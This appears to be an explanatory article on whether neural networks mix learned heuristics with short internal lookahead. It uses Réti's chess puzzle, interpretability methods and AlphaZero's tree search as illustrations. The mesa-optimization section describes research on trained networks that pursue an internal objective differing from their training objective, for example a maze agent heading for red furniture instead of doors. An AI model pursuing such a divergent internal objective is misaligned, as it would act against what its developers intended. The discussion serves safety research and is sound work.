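# Learned heuristics combined with limited internal lookahead in trained neural networks

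## What heuristics, evaluators and lookahead are

A neural network that plays chess, solves puzzles or writes text has to choose a move, a step or the next word. It can use learned rules of thumb that link features of the situation directly to an action. It can also compute where several possible actions lead and pick the one with the best result. Or it can combine the two by looking a few steps ahead and relying on a learned judgment from there. Training rewards good choices regardless of the method, so strong performance doesn't show which method a network uses, and researchers have to examine its internal computation to find out. The method matters because a network that works out consequences may act in ways it never did in training to reach outcomes that its internal scoring rates highly.

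### One chess position, three players

A puzzle that the chess master Richard Réti published in 1921 shows the difference. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. (Letters label the columns from left to right, and numbers label the rows starting from White's side.) White is to move and wants a draw. A pawn that crosses the board becomes a queen, which usually wins the game. Black's pawn needs four moves to do that, and White's king seems too far behind to catch it. White's pawn needs only two moves, but Black's king is close enough to capture it.

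A heuristic is a learned rule that takes little computation and maps features of the present situation to a judgment or action without working out the consequences. For example, a chess player who relies on patterns has seen thousands of endgames and learned that a free pawn belongs as far up the board as possible. She pushes hers to c7, but Black's king moves to b7 and wins the pawn, Black's own pawn promotes, and White loses. Her rule is decent and takes no time to apply, but it is wrong in this position.

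The exhaustive player goes through every continuation until the result is certain and finds that the king's diagonal step to g7 draws. A king covers as much ground diagonally as straight, so this one step brings it closer to both pawns. Suppose Black's pawn runs to h4 and White's king continues to f6. If the pawn runs on, White's king reaches its own pawn in time and both sides get a queen. If Black's king goes to b6 to attack White's pawn, White's king steps to e5, from where it can escort that pawn or turn back and catch Black's. Black can stop only one of these. The best line for both sides from a given position is called the principal variation, and here it ends with Black taking the c-pawn and White catching the h-pawn.

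This player combines lookahead and search, which are distinct. Lookahead means computing the consequences of possible future actions and letting them affect the present choice. Search means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating them and choosing among them. Someone who follows a single line to its end and then decides has looked ahead without searching. Search can also happen without lookahead, as when someone compares the prices of five kettles.

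The number of lines in an exhaustive search grows quickly with depth, which is the number of future steps the lookahead covers. If each step has *b* options (the branching factor), searching to depth *d* means examining roughly $b^d$ lines. White has only four legal moves in Réti's position. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) recounts Claude Shannon's calculation, in which a player has about 30 legal moves in an ordinary chess position. One move by each side then gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives about $10^{120}$.

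In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon proposed a formula $f(P)$ that estimates how good a position *P* is, so that a program can stop searching a line early and score the position it has reached. An evaluator is anything that scores a state or a plan in this way. Shannon distinguished programs that examine every line to a fixed depth (Type A, or brute force) from programs that follow only plausible moves (Type B), and he preferred Type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type A Strategy*, brute force nevertheless did very well from the 1970s on, because it proved hard to tell in advance which moves were implausible.

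The two-move player follows Shannon's plan. She considers each of her moves and each Black reply, a depth of 2, and then judges the resulting position by feel. She prefers White's king to be close to both pawns. As a formula, she adds the king's distance in steps to d7, where it would protect its own pawn's promotion, and its distance to Black's pawn, and a smaller sum is better. For each of her moves, she assumes Black will choose the reply that leaves her the largest sum.

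| White's move | Black's possible replies | Sum after the worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| king to g7 | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| king to h7 | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| king to g8 | 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| pawn to c7 | 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

After looking at 21 positions, she plays the king to g7, the same move as the exhaustive player. On her next turn the same procedure gives her f6, which is also right. It fails on the turn after that, with White's king on f6 and Black's king on b6. Her sum ranks e6 and f5 (4 each) ahead of e5 (5), but e5 is the only move that draws. She does not look far enough ahead to see Black's pawn get through, and her formula still rewards being near d7 when Black is about to take the pawn that made d7 matter. Searching deeper would fix this, as would an evaluator that could tell without lookahead whether a king can still catch a pawn.

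A system like hers, which uses both heuristics and limited lookahead to make a choice, is a hybrid. The networks in later sections learn their evaluator through training. This evaluator is often a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward from a given state. In chess, that is the expected result of the game. The sum of king steps is an evaluator but not a value function, because it does not estimate the game's result.

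A player's policy maps the current situation to probabilities over actions. The pattern player's policy puts nearly all its probability on the pawn push, while the other two players' policies put theirs on the move to g7. Someone who has memorized Réti's solution has the same policy in this position as the exhaustive player, but calculates nothing. To tell the two apart, one can examine how each of them reaches the move, or change the position and see whether the memorizer repeats the move when the reasons for it no longer apply, as may happen.

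### What a network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. Training adjusts the weights, which do not change afterward. A forward pass is one run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

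The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine, is strong even without an external search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a network of 15 layers and 109 million weights that takes in one board and outputs a probability for every legal move. The network uses the same 15 layers for an obvious recapture as for Réti's puzzle. If it looks ahead, each step that depends on an earlier one has to happen in a later layer.

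Leela's policy network is a transformer, the design that also underlies current language models. A transformer splits its input into positions (word fragments in a language model, the 64 squares in Leela) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each. Every layer adds something to these vectors. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, layer $\ell$ computes

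$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The MLP part transforms each position's vector on its own. Only the attention part moves information between positions. It computes three smaller vectors from each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and adds the correspondingly weighted mix of values to the position that issued the query. An attention head is one such mechanism, and a layer has several in parallel. In a chess network a head can in this way bring information about Black's pawn on h5 to the square g7, where White's king might go. In Leela any square can draw on any other. In a typical language model each position draws only on itself and the text before it.

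A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly to its own activations, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x)$, with the input *x* available at every step *t*. If training gets *F* to perform one step of lookahead, the network can repeat that step each time it applies *F*. A transformer's layers have separate weights, so a computation learned in layer 5 is not available in layer 6 unless training puts it there too. Language models recover some of the recurrence by running one forward pass for each token they generate and adding that token to their input, where later passes can use it.

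### Patching, ablation and probing

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state with its value from another input, to see whether the output depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one, and lets the rest of the pass go on as usual. If the output shifts from Rome toward Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark, and the model used it. Repeating this over all layers and positions produces a map of where the information travels. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a part *S* as

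$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where *M* measures, for instance, how strongly the model favours the correct answer, and $\tilde h_S$ is the activation from the other run.

The choice of the two inputs determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre sentence exposes the parts that deal with the landmark, while an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would expose the parts that track the language. The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from an intact run into a run on a spoiled input tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the results can differ. If a component works only when both *A* and *B* deliver the right signal, restoring *A* alone does not restore the answer, but spoiling *A* alone breaks it.

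Some models also have backup attention heads, which take over much of a head's work when researchers disable it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the replacement compensated for about 70% of what was lost, so disabling a head can make it look less important than it is.

Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and observes what breaks. This destroys everything the activation carried, the language and topic as well as the landmark. It can also push the network into internal states that no real input would produce, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence of how the network normally works. Patching is less prone to this problem, but its results can also depend on the researcher's choices. Experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), on models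 of up to 6 billion weights, showed that changing how the input was corrupted or how the effect was measured could lead to a different interpretation.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. If it does clearly better than chance on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still told past from present in these networks' activations with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same amount of mixed data, accuracy was 80 to 83%. Much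 of the tense information came from ready-made word representations. When the researchers started these from random numbers instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. The networks were small and predate today's language models, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the reasoning does.

A network's activations can contain information about a future move even if the network did not plan it. Suppose a probe can read White's third move in Réti's puzzle from the activations while the network is choosing the first. The network may have computed the third move in order to choose the first, or it may have recognized a familiar arrangement of pawns that happens to predict both. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises the same difficulty for language models, where information about later text can be a by-product of predicting the current word.

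Intervening on the information a probe finds can test whether the network uses it. One method that Barez and colleagues describe removes the direction *w*, along which the probe reads the information, from the activation, $\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$. If the network's behavior then changes, the network was using the information, provided that the removal affected nothing else. If the behavior stays the same, the network may still use the information, since there may be a second copy elsewhere. The experiments in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing equally many features that only the probe relied on. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behavior.

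### The mesa-optimizer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches possible weights for those that do well on the base objective, which the programmers chose. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is also an optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for below, as the counterpart to *meta*). Its objective, the mesa-objective, is whatever internal criterion gave good results during training, and nobody writes it down.

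The two objectives can therefore differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its internal objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and both would perform equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate skillfully to the furniture.

By their definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it optimizes nothing; its designer did the optimizing. The pattern player is not an optimizer, however many games her rules win. The exhaustive player is an optimizer whose objective is the result of the game. The two-move player is harder to classify. She searches, because she generates candidates, scores them and takes the best, but she optimizes a sum of king steps and doesn't consider the result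 of the game. For two moves she plays as if she wanted a draw, but her third move improves the sum and loses the game.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent one. In a footnote, they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. That concession matters more if real networks resemble the two-move player, as Leela's policy network seems to. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents future moves and relies on those representations in some positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reported that it processes information up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the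 results of lookahead in the same family of networks.

What lies between a set of heuristics and a full internal search, and does a system in that range pursue goals? Goal-directedness here means the degree to which a system's choices bring about the same outcome across varied and unfamiliar situations, including by indirect routes. Réti's king takes such a route when it saves the game by walking toward neither pawn in particular. The two-move player finds the start of this route but then strays from it.

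## Why a trained network might mix heuristics with a little search

Someone chose the two-move player's formula and search depth by hand, but a network gets both from training. There are reasons to expect training to produce something similar but messier. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) expect "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities", arguing mainly from how transformers are built.

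They contrast this with a "clean" procedure, one that a short program could express or that applies a single simple step repeatedly. Their standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many lines from the current position and explores those that have gone well further. Hobbhahn and Peigné doubt that networks contain such a procedure as a separate part. They also find Hubinger and colleagues' definition hard to apply, since a literal reading could cover a single attention layer, which scans many inputs and reweights them. So they treat mesa-optimization as a matter of degree, with GPT-3 doing somewhat more of it than GPT-2, and care mostly about how far ahead a system can plan.

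### The layer budget

A network with *n* layers can carry out only about *n* sequential steps in a forward pass. Hobbhahn and Peigné infer that a network that did one step of tree search per layer would probably do worse than one that used its layers for heuristics. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) had made a similar point four months earlier. At one position per layer, Leela's 15 layers could not search all of the two-move player's 21 positions.

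But a network could score all 21 positions in parallel, and the whole search would then take five sequential steps: make White's moves, make Black's replies, score the results, find the worst reply to each move, and pick the best move. Layer width also limits the search. With 30 legal moves per side, looking four moves ahead (two by each player) produces 810,000 positions, far more than a layer could plausibly represent separately. The limited number and width of layers therefore rule out long chains and wide trees. The network could still look a short way ahead over a few moves, but it would need a way to choose those moves that takes little computation.

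Some long chains also have shortcuts. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) includes a task that amounts to tracking a person on a ladder with positions 0 to 8. The person receives a long series of orders to go up, go down or stay, and an order that would take them off either end has no effect. Following the orders one by one takes one step per order, but a transformer can do the task with two attention layers. The first adds up the orders so far. The second finds the last time the person was at either end, so that only the orders after it matter. The trained network's attention patterns match this construction, though the paper calls that evidence preliminary. For problems with this kind of structure, a network can therefore handle more steps than it has layers. The result also fits the hypothesis, because the network did not simply follow the orders one by one.

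A transformer can't easily reuse a step, because a search that scores positions at several stages has to learn its evaluator again for each stage. NicholasKees and janus conclude that any algorithm with a reusable part therefore needs a long description in a transformer's weights, which probably discourages recursion. Training sometimes produces repeated steps anyway. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in binary trees, and that it learned a mechanism its layers apply one after another. The model in *Spectral Journey* itself, trained to predict shortest paths, instead relies on distances between learned vectors. The tasks and networks both differ, so the comparison doesn't show why training produced different methods.

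Hobbhahn and Peigné's third consideration is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has numbers by letting the features overlap. They argue that a network packing many computations into the same space will use that space best by doing several steps at once or by relying on compressed heuristics that miss some cases. A reader commenting on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* objected that this undercuts the argument about repetition, because a layer that can hold so much has room for its own copy of a general search procedure, especially one that helps on many tasks. Someone who was "very uncertain about this argument" replied that the copies would still probably take more room than something else would. Neither side had measured this, and superposition by itself seems to favor neither heuristics nor search.

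One reply to the layer argument is that recurrence removes the limit, as Hobbhahn and Peigné concede. Researchers have found planning behavior in recurrent networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Another reply is that a general search may be a much shorter program than the heuristics it replaces. NicholasKees and janus compare a book of optimal chess openings with a small program that works the openings out. However, the small program takes more computation to run, and a forward pass can do only a fixed amount.

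### Attention and the one-second grandmaster

Although a clean search is unlikely for the reasons above, Hobbhahn and Peigné explain how a network could still have "search-like abilities" through attention and the residual stream, the running sum of vectors to which every layer adds. Attention narrows many options to a few, the MLPs compute something about those few, and the residual stream stores the results. A network could therefore simulate different actions in some layers and evaluate them in later ones.

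This shows that a transformer has the capacity for a short search, but not that any transformer performs one, because attention weights need not represent where an action leads. Narrowing down possibilities is also too common to be a sign of search. NicholasKees and janus give the example of an image classifier, which reduces an enormous range of possible pictures to one label, layer by layer, without doing the sort of optimization that worries safety researchers. Strong play isn't conclusive evidence of search either. Hobbhahn and Peigné cite an Elo rating of 3055 for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, without its tree search, and they acknowledge that the network might either simulate moves or have heuristics that approximate the result of doing so.

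Their main analogy is a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She probably relies on heuristics rather than calculation, and many of those heuristics came from positions she once calculated at length. Her move is therefore shaped by past optimization, even though she isn't optimizing when she makes it.

The analogy shows that a process can use the results of search without searching, like the player who memorized Réti's solution. But it is weak support for a hybrid, because a grandmaster who calculates nothing is the pattern player with better patterns, and the dispute is over whether a forward pass resembles her one second or a longer think. A second comparison in the post fits the hypothesis better. Players with more time explicitly search a couple of steps ahead, drop most branches on instinct, and skip ahead where they already know the next five rounds of best play. Their heuristics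 decide which consequences to compute, and the lookahead still affects the move.

### Searching over something other than moves

A network might also search in a form that nobody would recognize as search. NicholasKees and janus measure a search by how far it narrows things down, so finding one solution among $2^N$ candidates takes *N* bits of optimization, and they ask where the bits come from. A player choosing one of 1,024 possible lines needs 10 bits. If her way of seeing the board leaves only 32 lines worth distinguishing, that supplies 5 bits, and comparing those 32 has to supply only the other 5.

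Chess masters seem to think in concepts that leave out most of the ways pieces could be arranged. They remember positions better than novices because they store groups of pieces as single units, and the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. If a network's concepts also leave out most arrangements, the candidates it compares may not look like moves or boards.

A trained network may even search over constraints instead of solutions. A traveler planning a long trip can decide early that she will need a flight and a way to the airport, whatever the rest of the plan. In Réti's puzzle, White could look for squares from which the king can still reach both pawns, without generating a full line of play. A probe trained to read future moves could then find nothing, even though the network searches. A positive result can mislead too. NicholasKees and janus point out that a probe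 for "king safety" in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, might be detecting the number of pieces on the board.

They disagree with Hobbhahn and Peigné about whether search would form a separate part of the network. They argue that a general search has to accept many different targets, so the target should be an input that the rest of the machinery can take or swap. Even a network with one fixed task would gain from this if it breaks problems into subproblems, each with its own target. Hobbhahn and Peigné answer in effect that most tasks don't need open-ended optimization, and that networks will use heuristics that carry over to some contexts and not others. The disagreement depends on how varied the training tasks are, and neither post gives evidence on that. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, concluded that the effort to find search inside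 networks may be too conceptually confused to be worth pursuing.

### Planning made of heuristics

The post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes the Heuristics Hypothesis. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup, a sum or a logical AND. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, a network generalizes by combining its heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The post also quotes an earlier prediction by AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that learned heuristics will become more general as systems grow more powerful but still won't separate neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search.

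The hypothesis is compatible with planning, because its definition is broad enough for heuristics to implement it. One function might turn "king on h8, diagonal step" into "king on g7". Another might turn "king on g7, pawn on h4" into "three steps apart". Neither looks ahead by itself in any interesting sense, but chained together they compute a consequence of a move. A bag of heuristics in this sense can therefore contain lookahead, unlike the pattern player's rule about free pawns.

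The post admits that this breadth makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable, because a large enough bag of simple functions can reproduce any computation. It relies instead on the claim that people will be able to understand the pieces. A commenter on *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* replied that logic gates are easy to understand but computers built from them are not. Another suggested limits that would give the hypothesis some content, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others below it and influences fewer than five above. The author agreed that limits would make the claim stronger but wanted more experiments first.

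A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 deciphers a shift of 13 especially well, presumably because that cipher is common online, and does better on small shifts than on large ones. In a discussion of this experiment, one commenter took the better performance on small shifts as a sign of real step-by-step reasoning. The author suggested a set of heuristics that each move a letter by one place and can combine only a limited number of times. Both explanations may well describe the same mechanism, so labeling it "reasoning" or "heuristics" may tell us little about how the model works.

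### Predictions that could fail

Hobbhahn and Peigné commit themselves to predictions that later evidence can contradict:

- Models trained on small optimization tasks such as the knapsack problem will not rediscover the recursive or the dynamic-programming solution. They will use heuristics that share aspects of it.
- The same holds for networks trained to solve mazes or to play chess.
- General-purpose models such as GPT-3 do not call an internal optimizer when they play chess. Most of their moves come from refined heuristics.
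- Such a model uses different circuits (groups of connected components that do a job together) to suggest a chess move and a Go move, although Monte Carlo tree search could handle both games.

The phrase about shared aspects makes the first two predictions less strict. For instance, Jenner and colleagues found that Leela relies on representations of future moves. This contradicts the claim that the network has no lookahead, but the prediction allows for some. The last prediction also needs care because chess and Go have different boards and notations, so some circuits would differ even if the two games shared a search procedure.

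The knapsack problem asks which items to pack, given a weight limit, so that their total value is as high as possible. Say the limit is 5, and the items are A (weight 4, value 7), B (weight 3, value 5) and C (weight 2, value 3). A natural heuristic takes the item with the most value per unit of weight first. That is A, after which nothing else fits, for a total of 7. Packing B and C gives 8. Dynamic programming finds this by solving every smaller problem once and storing the answers in a table, where

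$$dp[i][c] = \max\big(dp[i-1][c],\; dp[i-1][c-w_i] + v_i\big)$$

is the best value obtainable from the first *i* items with capacity *c*, and $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the weight and value of item *i*. (The second option applies only if the item fits.) The last entry compares 7, the best total without C, with 5 + 3, the best use of the remaining capacity plus C.

In *KNARsack*, Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) trained graph networks, which pass messages between connected nodes, on knapsack problems with up to 16 items and a capacity of up to 16. They trained one network using only the problems and the correct selections, and another system to fill in the dynamic-programming table and then read the solution off it.

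| Items, capacity | Exact solutions, answers only | Exact solutions, trained on the table |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 16 | 38.5% | 90.1% |
| 32, 32 | 0% | 51.0% |
| 64, 16 | 3.1% | 61.5% |
| 64, 64 | 0% | 0% |

The answers-only network seems not to have learned the table method, as Hobbhahn and Peigné would predict. Too few layers can't be the reason, because the network ran two rounds of message passing per item and the table needs one row per item. Požgaj and colleagues did not examine the network's internals, and each test used only 64 problems, so the result is stronger evidence about what the network failed to learn than about what it learned instead.

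Experiments with grammars provide evidence on the other side. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes GPT-style transformers trained to continue strings from artificial grammars, whose rules expand symbols into sequences of symbols over several nested levels. The classical way to check such a string is dynamic programming, which records whether a symbol *a* could have produced the stretch from *i* to *j* and builds long stretches out of adjacent shorter ones. The paper reports that, although the models had only seen strings, probes could read from their last layer which unit each position belonged to. On the hardest grammar for a standard GPT, probe accuracy ranged from 100% for the smallest units to 85.9% for the largest, compared with 45 to 71% for an untrained network. Attention also tended to link the end of one unit to the end of the adjacent unit, which is the connection that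 dynamic programming requires.

The paper concludes that the models mimic dynamic programming, but its probes and attention patterns do not show whether the output depends on the stored entries. The probes also cover only entries in the correct parse of the string, while the textbook method computes many others. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformer layers that compute such entries exactly. This shows that the architecture can implement the method, but not that training finds it.

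Commenters on Hobbhahn and Peigné's post raised another counterexample, a transformer that fits a model to example pairs in its input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* compares successive layers with successive steps of gradient descent, the method of gradually reducing error that is also used to train networks. If that is right, a transformer repeats one optimization step layer after layer. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* is a skeptical review of two papers on the subject. One commenter's own example also suggests that the layers don't literally repeat a step. He reported that a 12-layer transformer predicted about as well from its examples as a small network trained on them for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers cannot run 5,000 steps one after another, so the transformer must reach a similar result by some shorter route.

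## How a learned evaluator guides an explicit tree search

In AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, a hand-written search program uses a trained network. Because the search runs outside the network, anyone can inspect the candidate moves, their scores and each step of the choice. This makes these systems a natural model for what a hybrid inside a single network might look like. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) distinguishes such external planning from internal planning, in which a language model works through possible continuations in its own output.

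Using an estimate to guide a search is an old idea. The path-finding algorithm A* always extends the partial route with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost so far and *h* estimates the remaining cost. In games, Shannon's evaluator plays a similar role. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) recounts De Groot's psychological study of chess players, which found that players of every standard looked ahead in essentially the same way, but stronger players were better at judging positions and deciding which lines to extend.

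AlphaZero's network supplies both skills. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where *s* is a position, **p** is the policy, and *v* is the value, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

### One simulation

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that runs many simulations, each normally adding one position to a tree. For every move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the program stores three numbers: $N(s,a)$, how often it has followed that move; $Q(s,a)$, the average value of the positions it reached that way; and the prior $P(s,a)$, the probability the network's policy gave the move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the steps for AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and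 AlphaZero's search is nearly the same.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The score is
$$Q + \frac{c\,P\sqrt{n}}{1+N},$$
where *Q*, *P* and *N* are the three numbers stored for the move, and *n* is the total number of visits so far to all moves from the same position.
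2. Expansion: the program adds the new position to the tree and stores a prior for each move that leads on from it.
3. Evaluation: the network's value output scores the new position. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played such positions out to the end with fast, crude moves, but AlphaGo Zero relies on the network alone. If the game has already ended, the rules supply the result.
4. Backup: the program goes back along the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each average with the new value. The value changes sign from one move to the next, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

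The second term of the score is large for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The constant *c* sets the weight of this term relative to the averages found so far.

Suppose the program is searching Réti's puzzle with *c* = 1 and has completed 16 simulations from the root. Its policy, like the pattern player, favors pushing the pawn. The numbers below are invented and omit the king's move to g8. The averages are negative because White's best possible result is a draw, which scores 0.

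| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pawn to c7 | 0.6 | 10 | −0.70 | 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | −0.48 |
| king to g7 | 0.3 | 5 | −0.40 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | −0.20 |
| king to h7 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | −0.60 |

The program selects the king move to g7, although the policy gave the pawn move a higher probability. It then repeats the calculation for Black's replies and so on down the tree. If the new position it reaches gets a value of 0, the average for the king move rises to (5 × −0.40 + 0) / 6 = −0.33.

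If the averages stayed at the table's values and the search ran for 1,600 simulations, the program would follow the pawn push only while its second term made up for the gap of 0.30 to the king's move. That would stop before the 80th visit, since 0.6 × 40 / 80 = 0.30. By the same reasoning, the move to h7 would get fewer than 10 visits. At least 94% of the simulations would therefore go to g7, which the policy had rated at 30%. In match play, the program plays the most visited move.

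Unlike the two-move player, who assumed the worst reply to each of her moves, AlphaZero averages its evaluations of the positions it has reached. This average moves toward the worst case as the search visits the opponent's best replies more often. Silver and colleagues argue, without testing it separately, that averaging suits a learned evaluator because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas a search that takes minimums and maximums carries the largest error to the root.

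The policy makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the time. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialized chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of selectivity.

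### What lookahead guarantees

A lookahead of *h* steps can make up for some of an evaluator's errors, and under strict assumptions there is a limit on how much the remaining errors can cost. Consider a player who collects rewards over time and for whom a reward counts γ times as much if it comes one step later, with γ between 0 and 1. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total discounted reward that perfect play would collect from state *s*. The player's evaluator $\hat V$ is off by at most ε in any state. At each step she goes through every sequence of *h* actions, adds the rewards along the way to the discounted score of the final state, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Compared with perfect play, she loses at most

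$$\frac{2\gamma^h \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The derivation takes three steps.

- Looking one step ahead replaces the evaluator's score of a state with $\max_a\,[r(s,a) + \gamma \hat V(s')]$, where *r* is the reward and *s′* the next state. Each option is now off by at most γε, and so is the maximum. After *h* − 1 such steps, the error is at most $\xi = \gamma^{h-1}\varepsilon$.
- The last step compares the first actions. Their scores are off by at most γξ each, so an inferior action can win the comparison only if it is worse than the best one by no more than 2γξ.
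- She may make a mistake of this size at every step, and later ones count less. The total is at most $2\gamma\xi(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 2\gamma\xi/(1-\gamma)$, and inserting ξ gives the result.

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning with learned value functions, restates an established lemma that gives the one-step version, $2\gamma\xi/(1-\gamma)$. For γ = 0.9, the limit is 18ξ.

| Steps of lookahead, *h* | Largest possible loss |
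|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 ε |
| 2 | 16.2 ε |
| 3 | 14.6 ε |
| 5 | 11.8 ε |
| 10 | 7.0 ε |
| 20 | 2.4 ε |
| 50 | 0.1 ε |

Each extra step lowers the limit by 10%, and 29 steps bring it below ε. These are worst cases. An evaluator that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

The guarantee assumes that the player knows exactly what each action leads to and that she examines every sequence. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) drops both assumptions and gives the limit

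$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^h}\left[C(\varepsilon_m, h, \gamma) + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^h \varepsilon\right],$$

where $\varepsilon_m$ measures the error in the player's model of the world and $\varepsilon_p$ how far her search falls short of the best plan. The term *C* accumulates model error over the steps looked ahead, which is one reason why looking further can make decisions worse. The denominator is $1-\gamma^h$, which is what the argument above yields for a player who carries out all *h* planned steps before planning again.

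The guarantee is only a rough guide for AlphaZero. Its search is far from exhaustive, and a win in chess is worth the same after 20 moves as after 80, so γ is 1 and the formula gives no finite bound. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the two-move player, because her evaluator isn't a value function.

### Training the network on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero start with random weights and learn from games against themselves. In each position of these games, the search assigns every move a probability based on its visits,

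$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates. At τ = 1 the probabilities are simply shares of visits, so in the Réti example the king's move to g7 would get at least 0.94 and the pawn push at most 0.05. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

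The first term pulls the value *v* toward *z*, the result of the game. The second pulls the policy **p** toward the search's probabilities **π**. The third keeps the weights θ small, and its *c* is a different constant from the one in the selection formula. A network that had given the pawn push 60% would give it less the next time, and the next search would start from that better prior. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as a loop that uses search to improve the policy and game results to evaluate it.

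In chess, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of 44 million training games. Training on the results lets the network draw on past search in a single forward pass, whether or not it also looks ahead within that pass. The evaluator also reflects past search, because it learned to predict the outcomes of games between players that searched. Something similar holds for conventional engines. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Stockfish 16 scores positions with a network that learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which used human-written rules.

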